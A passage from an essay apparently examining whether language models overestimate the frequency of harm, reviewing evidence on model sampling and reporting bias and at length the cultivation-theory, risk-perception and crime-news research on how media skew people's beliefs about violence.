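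Models also have trouble producing events at the frequencies they state. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%. Repeating numbers from the prompt takes little knowledge, so their test with 100 questions from Pew opinion surveys is better evidence. When they asked the model for the distribution of answers to each question, it put 22% of the answers on the wrong options on average. When they had it answer as 100 simulated respondents and combined the results, 46% were on the wrong options. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had already found such a gap for opinions, and *Flipping Against All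 Odds* (2025) found one for coin flips.

This failure pushes a model toward whichever answer it gives the highest probability, rather than toward harm in particular. A model that had the true shares would name heart disease every time it was asked to invent one death, so a thousand such deaths would include no homicides. A model that simply copied the New York Times would name homicide every time. A model that had corrected only part of the skew, and still put homicide at 8%, might also name heart disease or cancer every time, so counting its answers would suggest that it underestimated murder. The model's stated number would differ from its behaviour, and neither the size nor the direction of the difference would reveal the skew.

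Post-training makes this much worse. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo 2, whose developers released every stage of its training, and measured how far its answers differed from a set of target distributions. The average distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.24 after pretraining and rose at each of three later stages, reaching 0.44. Further pretraining on code didn't have this effect on another model, Qwen2.5. A model that has only been pretrained is therefore a better subject for a study of implicit estimates, although the pretrained models in these tests weren't reliable either.

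Researchers can try to avoid the problem by reading the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers instead of counting its answers. But *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment* warns that these probabilities can also mislead, because they tend to concentrate on one or two options. They also depend on wording. Kauf and colleagues found that models' judgments of how plausible an event was carried over well from active to passive sentences, but less well when synonyms replaced the original words. A model might give "murder" a higher probability than "nephritis" partly because "nephritis" is an unusual word for kidney disease.

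*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that leading models are bad at generating random numbers but can convert random numbers from one standard distribution into another. A researcher could supply the random numbers and ask the model to turn them into causes of death. That might fix the sampling, but the model could write down its official figures and use them to look up a cause for each number. The researcher would then be measuring the explicit estimate a second time.

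### Whether larger models correct the skew

Early models amplified the skew in text. Shwartz and Choi compared the real frequency of various events, from blinking to being murdered, with how often web text mentions them and with the scores that three models gave them. All three models were further from the real frequencies than the text was, and they gave rare events such as dying more weight than the corpus did, which would mean a *λ* above 1 in the formula. The errors followed the training text to some extent. BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia and its many biographies of dead people, overestimated dying, while RoBERTa, which was trained on web text, overestimated being murdered or arrested. Some of the excess may be compression, since the models gave every event at least a small score while the counts for some were zero. Shwartz and Choi also caution that such scores aren't really frequencies.

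The main evidence that scale helps comes from Liu and colleagues' study of object colours. "Green banana" is more common in books than "yellow banana", and choosing the colour that appeared most often with each object in books gave the right answer for 44% of objects with one typical colour. The small models did no better. After five worked examples, the largest GPT-3 got 82% right and the largest PaLM 81%. As PaLM grew, its answers on the full set of objects moved closer to people's judgments and slightly further from the counts in books, so the larger versions weren't just reproducing those counts more closely.

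Those successes depended partly on how the researchers asked. Without the worked examples, the largest PaLM got only 53% of the single-colour objects right. The prompt also asked about the colour of "most" objects of a kind, and Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned that unusual colours seldom appear in sentences with "most". That would correct for reporting bias, but it would depend on the prompt asking about what is typical. The task also tested only whether models ranked the colours correctly. A model passes if it ranks yellow above green for bananas, even if it greatly overestimates the number of green ones, and a model that put homicide at 8% could pass by the same standard.

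More training helps models distinguish degrees of unlikelihood. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) compared descriptions of improbable events, such as washing your hair with detergent, with impossible ones, such as washing it with a rainbow. The model they tracked during training learned to separate the impossible from the nonsensical before it learned to separate the improbable from the impossible. The probabilities that several models gave to the descriptions also predicted how likely people thought the events were. But agreement with people is a doubtful standard for harm, because people may also overestimate how common it is.

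The best case against relying on scale is *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that combine images with text. People who caption photos rarely mention where things are, how many there are or what is absent. By the paper's estimate, only 0.1% of the captions in one very large collection gave useful information about spatial position. Larger models and more data of the same kind didn't produce the missing skills. Training on captions from people who were told to include such details did help, so models could learn from this information when the captions contained it.

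The captions hardly ever gave the position of a cat in a photo, but the corpus does include the number of homicides. Kamath and colleagues' result is therefore a stronger warning about harms that nobody counts, such as arguments between neighbours that turn violent, than about homicide. A larger model probably has the right number for homicide, but it is unclear when the model uses it.

A larger model incurs a lower training penalty because it fits its corpus more closely in every context, so it should give better figures where the text contains statistics and better imitations of crime stories where the text contains crime stories. Where a prompt could lead to either, the best prediction is still a mixture of what people write, and making the model larger doesn't move that mixture toward the real frequency. This suggests that, at least before post-training, the estimates a model states explicitly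 should improve with scale faster than those implicit in its other output. Researchers could check by running the equal-frequency comparison on small and large models from one family, once with direct questions about numbers and once with tasks that depend on those numbers without asking for them.

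## Surveys of television viewers and the dispute over them

Gerbner and Gross (1976), in *Living with Television*, set out the method that most later surveys of television viewers followed. Researchers count what television shows, ask people about the real world, and check whether heavy viewers' answers are closer to television's version than light viewers' answers are. The surveys offer evidence on whether a learner copies the skew in what it takes in, though the learners here are people rather than language models.

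### What television showed and what viewers believed

Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980), in *Trends in network television drama and viewer conceptions of social reality*, describe how they measured violence on television. From 1967 onward, coders watched samples of evening drama and weekend children's programmes on the American networks. They recorded physical violence only if it was unambiguous, meaning that someone hurt or killed a person or credibly threatened to. By 1979 the researchers had data on 1,674 programmes and 4,785 major characters. Four in five programmes contained violence, and nearly two-thirds of the major characters committed or suffered it. That share was about 55% in evening drama alone, and the children's programmes, mostly cartoons, raised the overall figure. For the real world, the researchers used a rate of 0.32 violent crimes per 100 people.

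They then used the differences between life on television and real life to write questions with two possible answers. One question asked people how likely they were to be involved in some kind of violence in any given week, and offered "about one in ten" or "about one in a hundred". The researchers called the higher number the "television answer" because it was closer to life on television. *Audience Research* notes that the questions never mentioned television, since the theory doesn't require viewers to know where their beliefs came from.

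People also said how many hours of television they watched on an average day. In most of the national surveys in the 1980 report, light viewers watched less than two hours and heavy viewers more than four. The researchers subtracted the percentage of light viewers who gave the television answer from the percentage of heavy viewers who gave it, and called the gap the "cultivation differential".

A national survey in March 1979 asked whether elderly people were more likely than any other age group to be victims of violent crime. They weren't, so researchers counted agreement as the television answer.

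| Age of respondent | Light viewers who agreed | Heavy viewers who agreed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 71% | 68% | −3 |
| 30–54 | 74% | 78% | +4 |
| Over 55 | 75% | 88% | +13 |

Gerbner and colleagues describe the result for people over 55 as one of the strongest they had ever found. But three-quarters of light viewers in that age group were also wrong, so most of the error was present even without heavy viewing.

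It also isn't clear that viewers learned this error from television. In the researchers' own count of evening drama, 26% of older women took part in violence, compared with 40% of all women, and 45% of older men did, compared with about 60% of all men. Older women who did take part were usually the victims, by about six to one. Viewers might conclude that old women were in special danger if they noticed who got hurt in fights, or that old people were fairly safe if they noticed that old people got into fights less often than others. The survey counted only the first conclusion as learning from television.

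### What happened when critics added controls

Heavy viewers differ from light viewers in many ways. They tend to have less education and less money, which may make them more fearful regardless of how much they watch. A factor that influences both exposure and belief, and so creates a link between them, is called a confounder.

Gerbner and colleagues knew this and compared heavy and light viewers within groups, such as people who had been to college and people who hadn't. But controlling for confounders one at a time can leave much of their combined effect in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that little schooling and a rough neighbourhood each have a correlation of .3 with heavy viewing and .3 with fear, and that the two are unrelated to each other. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.) Viewing and fear would then have a correlation of .18 even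 if television had no effect. Controlling for either factor alone would lower it to about .10. A researcher might conclude from those two results that schooling and neighbourhood don't explain the link, but controlling for both together would reduce it to zero.

Michael Hughes (1980) and Paul Hirsch (1980, 1981) reanalysed the surveys that Gerbner's team had used. Jamieson and Romer (2014), in *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas*, report that the effects of viewing disappeared once Hughes and Hirsch added demographic controls. The two critics argued that groups with low incomes or little education both watched more television and trusted other people less.

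Gerbner and colleagues accepted the criticism on one measure, agreement with bleak statements about society, such as that it is hardly fair to bring a child into the world. They had reported that heavy viewers were more likely to agree with these statements, but now wrote that the overall association seemed to disappear when several controls were applied at once. They replied that it persisted among people with some college education. With eight controls, the correlation was .14 in that group, .01 among those who had only finished high school and −.03 among those who hadn't finished it.

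The college group had only about 240 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .01 to .26. The difference between this group and the high school group is also small enough to be due to chance. A researcher who splits a sample by education, income, age, race and sex will usually find a link in some subgroup, and this one would be more convincing if the team had predicted it in advance.

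On other measures, though, the critics' conclusion was too strong. The correlation between viewing and mistrust of other people was .12 before controls, and smaller but still statistically significant after all of them. For an index of five questions about crime and violence in the 1979 survey, the correlation fell from .16 to about .10. Potter, in *Cultivation Theory and Research* (1994), reviewed two decades of these studies and found that most researchers who used controls reported only small reductions. A weak link therefore often remains, but it isn't necessarily an effect of television, because researchers can control only for what a survey measured, and only as accurately as it was measured.

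Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald interviewed people at home in Toronto for a study published in 1979. Jamieson and Romer report that heavy viewing no longer predicted fear in that study once Doob and Macdonald took account of the amount of crime in each neighbourhood. A plausible explanation is that people who live on dangerous streets have good reason to stay in at night, so they watch more television, but they would be afraid even without it.

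Hirsch found another problem by looking separately at people who watched no television. They were usually counted as light viewers, defined as people who watched less than two hours a day. If television makes people fearful, nonviewers should be the least fearful. In Hirsch's reanalysis, as Potter describes it, they were the most fearful and alienated.

Defenders of the theory can argue that people without television were an odd group. By the late 1970s almost every American household had a set, and those who avoided it may have been very poor, ill, isolated or unusually hostile to modern life. This defence is reasonable, but anyone who makes it accepts that how much people watch depends on the rest of their lives, which is what the critics were saying about heavy viewers.

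The best evidence from Gerbner's team that viewing comes before fear was a study that followed New Jersey schoolchildren from one year to the next. Children who watched more television in one year scored higher the next year on mistrust and on an index of beliefs about violence, even with their earlier scores, IQ and social class held constant. This result is much harder to explain by social class than a correlation from a single survey. But Gerbner and colleagues also found that fear and mistrust seemed to influence later viewing. They correctly point out that both can be true, but if so, a survey taken at one moment combines the two effects, and the size of the correlation does not measure television's effect.

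### Mainstreaming and resonance

Gerbner's team answered the critics mainly with two new ideas about why the link differs between groups.

Mainstreaming means that heavy viewers from different backgrounds come to share one outlook. The clearest example comes from the question about the chance of being involved in violence. Among people with low incomes, 84% of both light and heavy viewers gave the television answer. Only 62% of light viewers with higher incomes gave it, but heavy viewers with middle or high incomes gave it almost as often as people with low incomes. On this account, television raised the estimates of people who started out less worried and had little effect on those who were already worried.

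Mainstreaming can also lower fear or mistrust. Non-white respondents were more mistrustful than white respondents on average, but those who watched more television were slightly less mistrustful than those who watched less, with a correlation of −.10. Among white respondents, mistrust rose with viewing, as is usual.

Resonance is the idea that television influences people more when it matches their own experience. Someone who lives in a high-crime area and watches crime on television gets what Gerbner and colleagues call a "double-dose" of the same message. They used this idea to reinterpret the Toronto study, in which the link between viewing and fear was concentrated in high-crime parts of the city. Doob and Macdonald took this as a sign that neighbourhood crime had created the overall link, while Gerbner's team thought it made people more susceptible to television. Both explanations are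 consistent with a correlation that appears in only one kind of neighbourhood.

The team tried to repeat the Toronto comparison with the American survey of 1979. They had no crime figures for respondents' neighbourhoods, so they used income instead, assuming that poorer city dwellers lived in more dangerous areas. The table gives the correlation between viewing and the five-question index.

| Group | Before controls | After all controls |
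|---|---|---|
| City, low income | .26 | .13 |
| City, high income | .05 | .00 |
| Outside cities, low income | .10 | .10 |
| Outside cities, high income | .20 | .12 |

The two city rows match what resonance predicts, but the other two are a problem for it. Well-off people outside the cities presumably had the least crime around them, yet their correlation after controls was almost the same as that of poor city dwellers. Well-off city dwellers stand out because viewing made no difference for them, and neither idea obviously explains why.

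A defender could say that mainstreaming was at work outside the cities and resonance inside them. That would fit the numbers, but such replies are hard to test because different results can all be counted as support. A link that is strongest among people who were already afraid counts as resonance, while one that is strongest among people who weren't afraid, or that reverses among people who were, counts as mainstreaming. Gerbner and colleagues wrote openly that positive and negative correlations can both count as evidence of cultivation, depending on where a group starts.

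The researchers even gave opposite explanations for the same income group in the same survey. On the single question about involvement in violence, viewing made no difference to the answers of people with low incomes, which the researchers explained by mainstreaming. On the five-question index, which included that question, the link with viewing was stronger for people with low incomes than for anyone richer, which they explained by resonance. Their rule for choosing between the two was that resonance applies to matters of special personal relevance. But the chance of getting caught up in violence is surely relevant to poor people who live in cities, so the rule would have wrongly predicted resonance on the first question.

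Researchers can test both ideas if they state their predictions in advance. For mainstreaming, they would name the groups and measure how far apart the light viewers in those groups are. They would then predict that the heavy viewers will be closer together, and closer to what television shows rather than just closer to the middle. This distinction matters because people who are unsure or careless also give answers nearer the middle (the compression described earlier), which could make groups of heavy viewers look alike even if they had learned nothing in common from television. Compression could explain the result for mistrust, but it is a poor explanation for the 84%, since guessing between two answers would pull people toward 50%.

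To test for resonance, researchers would need police or victimisation figures for each neighbourhood, and would need to predict that fear rises more steeply with viewing where local crime is higher. They would also need to check that people in high-crime areas don't vary more in how much danger they face. The residents of the worst blocks in a high-crime district may both watch more television and fear crime more, which would recreate the original confounder on a smaller scale and produce the same pattern as resonance.

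### How to measure viewing and belief

Potter argues that researchers in the dispute about controls are wrong to take the measurements for granted. Nearly everything in these studies depends on people's own reports of how much they watch. At the time of his review, no cultivation researcher had observed viewing directly. When Robert Hawkins and Suzanne Pingree had people keep a viewing diary and rate how often they watched each type of programme, the two measures agreed poorly for every type except cartoons, where the correlation was still only .46.

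Poor measurement can make the evidence for the theory look weaker or stronger than it is. Random errors in reported hours make any real link look weaker. For instance, if only half of the variation in reported hours reflects real differences in viewing, a true correlation of .14 would show up as about .10. Errors that aren't random are more worrying because they could create a link where none exists. People who feel housebound and miserable may overstate both their viewing hours and the danger outside.

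The line between light and heavy viewing also varied from study to study. Someone who watched three hours a day would have been a heavy viewer for Volgy and Schwarz in 1980 but a medium viewer for Morgan in 1986. In 1989, Ogles and Sparks would have called that person's viewing "excessive", because their top group began at 20 hours a week. Hirsch had complained about this inconsistency early on. Gerbner's team replied that "light" and "heavy" were always relative to the sample.

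Potter thinks this reply misses the point. Where researchers draw the line between groups of viewers would matter little if fear rose steadily with every hour of viewing, but if fear rises, levels off and then falls, moving the line can turn a positive result into a negative one. Potter divided the same viewing figures from school students into groups in four different ways and found that he could get almost any result. The relationship was not a straight line on any of his four measures, and for three of them the best simple fit was a curve that changes quickly among people who watch very little and hardly at all after that. He recommends plotting the whole relationship rather than comparing two or three groups.

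Potter points out that the survey's two answer options, 10% and 1%, match neither television nor real life. By the researchers' own figures, a television character's chance of being involved in violence was between 30% and 64%, depending on whether minor characters count, and a real person's was about a third of 1%.

The question also asked about a single week, while the crime figure covers a year. Spread over 52 weeks, 0.32 crimes per 100 people comes to roughly one person in 16,000 each week, so the "real-world" answer of one in a hundred was about 160 times too high. Gerbner and colleagues mention a victim survey that found 3.3 violent crimes per 100 people, ten times the figure they used. Even with that figure, one in a hundred is about 16 times too high. "Involved in some kind of violence" is broader than being the victim of a crime, since it could cover a shove in a bar or a fight that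 the respondent started. But nobody knows the weekly rate of such incidents, so there is no correct answer to compare the responses with.

A light viewer who chose "one in a hundred" may therefore have greatly overestimated violence and still counted as realistic. The answer shows only which of two high numbers a person prefers, and the question would be just as uninformative for a language model. Letting respondents give any number, as Potter suggested, works better for both people and models.

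Wording can also change what a question measures. Cultivation researchers distinguish first-order measures, estimates of how common things are, from second-order measures, attitudes such as fear or mistrust. Ogles and Sparks asked people how afraid they were of each of 16 crimes, then how likely they thought they were to become a victim of each one. Potter reports that the two sets of answers shared only about a fifth of their variance. The questions about fear gave stronger evidence of cultivation for most of the crimes.

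The question about a language model is whether it overestimates how common harm is, which corresponds to a first-order measure, but much of the best-known evidence about viewers concerns fear and mistrust, which are second-order measures. Someone can feel nervous walking to the car after a frightening drama and still know that the car park is safe. It is also hard to say what television teaches about second-order measures. Crime dramas are violent, but the police usually catch the criminal, so a viewer could reasonably conclude that the world is well protected.

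### What pooling the studies can settle

Despite these criticisms, Potter accepted that the studies as a whole found a persistent positive relationship between viewing and belief. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have also found one. Jamieson and Romer cite an early meta-analysis by Michael Morgan, a member of Gerbner's team, that found an average correlation of .091. In 2021, Morgan published a much larger one with Erik Hermann and James Shanahan, which combined 3,842 effects from 406 separate samples and found an average of .107.

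Squaring the correlation of .107 gives the share of variance that viewing and belief have in common, which is about 1%. If people were split into heavier-viewing and lighter-viewing halves, and both measures follow a bell curve, about 53% of the heavier half would score above the median on belief, compared with 47% of the lighter half. That difference is too small to be useful for predicting an individual viewer's beliefs, though a shift of this size across a whole country could still matter.

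With so many samples, the average is very unlikely to be due to chance. But pooling removes only the errors that differ from study to study. If poverty leads people to watch more television and to feel less safe in nearly every sample, it raises nearly every correlation, and so raises the average of all 406. A single factor with a correlation of about .33 with both viewing and belief would produce the average of .107 by itself. Education had a correlation of −.28 with mistrust in the surveys that Gerbner and colleagues used, so it wouldn't take many such factors to produce that average together.

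The 2021 analysis found that the effect had stayed about the same for five decades and varied little between types of study, and interpreted this as evidence of an enduring relationship between television and belief. An enduring confounder could equally explain it, since people with less money have probably watched more television throughout that time. The effects were also larger in smaller samples, which often happens when small studies are published only if they find an effect. If that happened here, the true average is below .107. The average also covers every kind of belief studied in cultivation research, including beliefs about divorce, wealth and the number of women who are doctors, so it isn't an estimate of how much television inflates beliefs about harm.

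Researchers also disagree about what kind of viewing matters. Gerbner's theory is about television as a whole, and the 2021 analysis supports it on this point, because the effect was stronger for total viewing than for particular types of programme. Several surveys of fear of crime suggest instead that the type of programme matters more. Jamieson and Romer describe one in Florida that linked fear to television and radio news, and a national one that found a weak link with crime shows but none with total hours. These results are compatible with the 2021 analysis if total viewing affects many beliefs slightly and crime coverage affects beliefs about crime in particular. They are also compatible with frightened people choosing to follow crime news.

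*Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) combined 460 effects from 66 samples and found an average effect of .123. Effects were larger for exposure to specific types of content than for general use, as we would expect if exposure to a topic changes beliefs about it. But people and recommendation systems select social media content much more finely than anyone could select network programmes in 1976, so prior interests and fears have more room to create the link between exposure and belief.

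Such effects may not be stable either. *Is time of the essence?* (2026) combined 588 results, with more than half a million participants, from seven theories of media effects and found that effects had become smaller over time. Changes in research methods and technology both seemed to contribute. The overall decline may not hold for every theory, so it doesn't directly contradict the stable average for cultivation. It is still a reason for caution about the large effects in early studies, because better methods tend to shrink effects that were partly artefacts. The 2021 analysis itself found that the link with total viewing had weakened.

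### Local crime news

Recent surveys about news have the same ambiguity. Pew Research Center's *The link between local news coverage and Americans’ perceptions of crime* describes the January 2024 survey of 5,146 American adults mentioned earlier. Those who often got local crime news were about three times as likely to be highly concerned about crime as those who rarely or never did. People who sometimes got such news were in between, at 19%.

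This difference is much larger than in most cultivation studies, but Pew Research Center cautions that the survey can't show which factor influences the other. Doob and Macdonald's objection about neighbourhood crime applies here too.

The survey's measure of exposure strengthens this objection because it counts news heard from other people. Americans were about as likely to get local crime news from friends, family and neighbours (71%) as from local news outlets (70%). Someone whose neighbours talk about break-ins every week would count as a frequent consumer of crime news even if they followed no news outlet, and the neighbours may talk about break-ins that often because they happen that often.

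The survey results do suggest that coverage is skewed. About 32% of Americans saw news about violent crime at least weekly and 37% saw news about property crime, although property crime is about five times as common. But people can be concerned about crime without overestimating it. To find out whether frequent followers of crime news have a distorted idea of how common crime is, researchers would have to ask them to estimate the rate where they live and compare their answers with the actual rate.

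Comparing heavy and light consumers can also hide an effect. Gerbner and colleagues argued that nearly everyone is exposed to television's version of the world to some extent, so there is no truly unexposed group for comparison, and that light viewers may pick up that version from other people. The same could be true of crime news. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, at least 60% of Americans said that crime had risen nationally over the previous year, although the violent crime rate fell by nearly half over the whole period. If news coverage spread that belief even to people who rarely follow the news, comparing frequent and infrequent followers would miss most of its effect. But an error that nearly everyone shares could also have another cause, such as a general tendency to think that things used to be better, and a survey of this kind can't distinguish between these causes.

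## Experiments and time series with people

The surveys compare people who chose how much television to watch, so whatever influenced that choice may also explain their beliefs. An experimenter can instead assign people to groups at random, which should balance out differences in income, temperament and neighbourhood. A time series avoids part of the problem by following one population over many years. A country's education and income change slowly, so they are unlikely to explain why fear rose one year and fell the next.

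Psychologists have also asked people for numerical estimates and compared them with official statistics. The cultivation surveys couldn't do this properly because they offered only two answers, and often both were wrong.

### Estimating causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked Americans about 41 causes of death, from botulism to heart disease. In one experiment, 74 people who had answered an advertisement in a campus newspaper estimated how many Americans died of each cause in a year. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and told the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. The table gives the average estimates for some of the causes. (The averages are geometric means, which a few wild guesses affect less than ordinary averages.)

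| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate by people told about road deaths | Estimate by people told about electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Accidental falls | 17,425 | 2,585 | 2,768 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Emphysema | 21,730 | 3,009 | 2,696 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |

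Participants tended to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, as compression predicts. Among those told about road deaths, overestimates gave way to underestimates at about 800 deaths a year. Homicide caused far more deaths than that, and both groups estimated less than half the true number.

The study found that people overestimated homicide only relative to other causes of death that are about as common, though it is often cited as proof that we overestimate homicide. The first group's estimate for homicide was about twice what the general pattern predicted for a cause of that frequency, while its estimate for diabetes was about a third of the prediction.

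The study therefore includes real comparisons between harms of equal frequency. Tornadoes and lightning killed similar numbers of people, yet participants' estimates were five to seven times higher for tornadoes. Homicide and accidental falls also killed about equal numbers. The group told the number of road deaths gave estimates more than three times higher for homicide than for falls, but the group told the number of electrocutions gave estimates only a third higher. Changing this one number in the instructions greatly changed the apparent bias, so researchers who ask a language model such questions should vary the reference figure too.

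Lichtenstein and colleagues then looked for an explanation in the local newspaper. On 184 days in 1975, it reported 278 deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide, although suicide was more common. It reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. The more deaths it reported from a cause, the higher people's estimates for that cause tended to be relative to the general pattern, with a correlation of almost .6. This fits the idea that readers copy the skew in the news. But newspapers may cover tornadoes for the same reason that people remember them, and a correlation across 40 causes can't separate the two explanations.

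Other students were better at judging how often words appear in print, so the errors about deaths don't simply reflect a poor sense of frequency. When these students compared pairs of words, the correlation between the judged and true ratios was .90, compared with .69 for causes of death (both on a logarithmic scale). People see thousands of words a day but few deaths, and they learn of many deaths only through reports. So they seem to learn frequencies quite well from what they read, which is a problem when what they read is skewed.

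Warning people didn't help. The researchers told 30 students that publicity and vividness distort judgments of how common causes of death are, and asked them to compensate. On 31 pairs of causes, they did no better than 22 students who got no warning. In a second attempt, students saw wrong answers from the earlier experiment and tried to improve on them. On average, about 54% of those who also read an explanation of the bias got closer to the truth, compared with 52% of those who didn't. Knowing that the news exaggerates some causes of death isn't enough to correct for the exaggeration, because a reader also needs to know which causes it exaggerates and by how much.

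### Whether the pattern holds up

The 1978 conclusion about dramatic causes came from inspecting a graph, without a statistical test. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, ran a statistical test on the 1978 data and on later data from Germany and Switzerland. Pachur classed 22 of the causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, then ranked all of them by actual deaths, by media coverage and by people's estimates.

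Coverage was skewed in all three countries. Relative to their true ranks, dramatic causes ranked about ten places higher in media coverage than undramatic ones. In people's estimates, the gap was only about one place and was reliable only in the 1978 data. The German and Swiss results were each about five times more probable if drama made no difference than if it did.

Pachur concludes that the media are biased but people's minds aren't. That conclusion is somewhat too strong. When Pachur added eight more sets of estimates, the overall test became inconclusive, with a gap of about two places and a plausible range from zero to four. Ranks can also hide large errors. As Pachur acknowledges, someone could triple the figure for homicide and move it only a place or two.

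Averaging over 22 dramatic causes may also hide an effect on a few of them. The German data come from *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005), in which the median estimate for homicide was 1,000 deaths a year, against a true figure of 800. The median estimate for emphysema was 398, although it killed 2,790 people. Equal compression can't reverse the order of two causes, so this looks like the skew that news coverage would produce. But the median estimate for drowning, which Pachur also classed as dramatic, was 51, although it killed 538 people. Anyone who searches a list of 41 causes can find a pair that fits a theory, so the homicide result justifies a new test but doesn't settle the question.

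### Newspapers or acquaintances

Hertwig and colleagues tested several possible mechanisms for how people estimate how common risks are. They showed participants pairs of risks, asked which was more common, and compared the choices with each mechanism's predictions.

One mechanism was recall of deaths among personal contacts. The researchers asked a separate group of 40 people how many of their relatives, friends and acquaintances had died of each cause. With invented numbers, if that group recalled 30 deaths from one cause and 10 from another, this mechanism predicts that about three-quarters of participants would choose the first. The researchers also moved the counts slightly toward the average. Another mechanism used the number of times each risk appeared in a German archive of more than a billion words, mostly from newspapers. Under a third mechanism, people know the true frequencies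 but pull them a tenth of the way toward the average, a mild form of compression.

For the 1978 list of causes, predictions from personal contacts and from compression each correlated at .67 with people's choices, while predictions from newspaper mentions correlated at .43. Newspaper mentions did best for types of cancer, at .80, but their correlation for infectious diseases was −.25. Across 14 comparisons in two studies, personal contacts and compression each predicted best in five and tied in one. Measures of how familiar a risk's name was, which included newspaper mentions, predicted best in the other three.

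Pachur's later analysis is consistent with this. When it controlled for true frequency and personal contacts, media coverage predicted people's estimates only in the 1978 data. Personal contacts predicted them in all three countries.

These results are evidence against the simple idea that people estimate risks by counting the stories they have read. However, personal contacts can't explain most estimates of rare harms. When Hertwig and colleagues tested individuals on types of cancer and infectious disease, people recalled more acquaintances with one disease than the other in only 24% of comparisons, mainly because many knew nobody who had had either. Few people know several murder victims, so their estimates of homicide must come from somewhere else. The compression mechanism doesn't explain where, since it assumes that people already know roughly how common each risk is.

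The nearest thing to acquaintances in a language model's corpus is other people's writing about their own families, in obituaries and personal blogs.

### Examples from fiction

The psychologist L. J. Shrum developed the best-known account of how television could affect frequency estimates. People rarely know how common something is, so when asked, they judge by how easily examples come to mind. Heavy viewers have seen many murders and courtroom trials on screen, so examples come to them quickly, and they fail to discount the fictional ones.

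O'Guinn and Shrum found in 1997 that people who watched a lot of soap operas gave higher estimates of how common affluence was, and gave them faster. We would expect faster answers if examples came easily to mind. Holbert, Shah and Kwak (2004), in *Fear, Authority, and Justice*, cite work by Rick Busselle and Shrum in which media use made it easier to recall examples of events common in television stories, such as drug busts and murders.

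Shrum, Wyer and O'Guinn (1998), in *The Effects of Television Consumption on Social Perceptions*, tested more directly whether reminding people of the source would shrink the effect. In two studies, some participants answered questions about their television viewing before estimating how common crime and certain occupations were, which reminded them where their examples might have come from. Others were told that television can influence such estimates. Without a reminder, heavy viewers gave higher estimates than light viewers. With either reminder, heavy viewers gave lower estimates, close to those of light viewers, whose estimates hardly changed.

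Careful thought had a similar effect in an experiment Shrum published in 2001. Some participants gave the first answer that came to mind, while others expected to have to justify their answers. Heavier viewers gave higher estimates than lighter viewers when they answered quickly or got no special instructions, but not when they answered carefully. Meltzer and Schnauber (2015), in *Specific Situations or Specific People?*, note that quick thinking is the default in everyday life. If so, the effect of viewing should appear in most ordinary judgments, and a researcher who encourages careful answers could easily miss it.

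These experiments improve on the surveys even though nobody assigned people to watch more or less television. If heavy viewers gave higher estimates of crime only because they lived in more dangerous places, asking about their viewing habits first shouldn't lower those estimates, since it wouldn't change where they live. The critics' explanation therefore doesn't easily explain the drop. Participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for and adjusted their answers to avoid seeming gullible. That is plausible for those who were told about television's influence, but less so for those who only reported their viewing first.

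The reminders removed the difference between heavy and light viewers, but they didn't necessarily make anyone accurate. Light viewers can be badly wrong too, as the cultivation surveys found. This may explain why reminders worked for Shrum and colleagues while warnings failed in 1978. Heavy viewers can match light viewers by ignoring some examples from television, but to match the official statistics, people would also need better information.

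Shrum holds that people usually don't discount what they learn from the media unless something prompts them, while Pachur suggests that they often do. Both could be right if the effect is small. The average correlation in cultivation studies is only about .1, and an effect of that size could produce a difference between heavy and light viewers without visibly reordering a list of 41 causes of death. The task may also matter, because someone estimating national deaths for dozens of causes may think harder than someone answering a quick question about crime.

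### Violence in drama from year to year

Jamieson and Romer's time series covers popular evening dramas on American television from 1972 to 2010. Coders watched about 475 hours and counted violent sequences, meaning uninterrupted stretches in which characters tried to injure or kill someone. The rate fell from 6.5 an hour in 1972 to 1.4 in 1996, then rose to 3.7 in 2010.

The polling company Gallup measured fear by asking Americans whether there was anywhere within a mile of home where they would be afraid to walk alone at night. The share who said yes was 42% in 1972, 30% in 2001 and 37% in 2010. Two series that fall and then rise will correlate even if they are unrelated, so Jamieson and Romer fitted a smooth curve to each and analysed only how far each year departed from it. In effect, they tested whether Americans were unusually fearful in years when dramas were unusually violent.

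The correlation between the departures was only .22, which could easily be chance with 25 years of data. A link appeared once the model included the national violent crime rate and the public's view of whether local crime was rising. In that model, each additional violent sequence per hour was associated with an increase of about one percentage point in the share of Americans who were afraid, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 1.4 points. Over the whole range of television violence in the study, that would be about five points.

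Real crime tended to be low for its period in years when dramas were especially violent, which could have hidden an effect of television until these adjustments were made. But with so few data points, each choice about curves and controls makes it more likely that a link will appear by chance. The comparison also used television and fear from the same year, so it can't show which changed first.

The researchers found no link between violence in dramas and people's perceptions of crime. They conclude that drama can frighten viewers without changing their beliefs about the world. They think viewers become absorbed in the story and feel the characters' fear, but don't take the story as evidence about their own neighbourhood.

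The data support only part of this conclusion, because the measure of perceptions was Gallup's question about whether there was more or less crime in people's area than a year earlier. Someone who overestimates crime tenfold can still correctly answer that it fell. The study therefore gives some evidence that violent drama raises fear, and some that it doesn't affect beliefs about whether crime is rising or falling. It didn't measure whether people overestimate how much crime there is.

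### Hours against years

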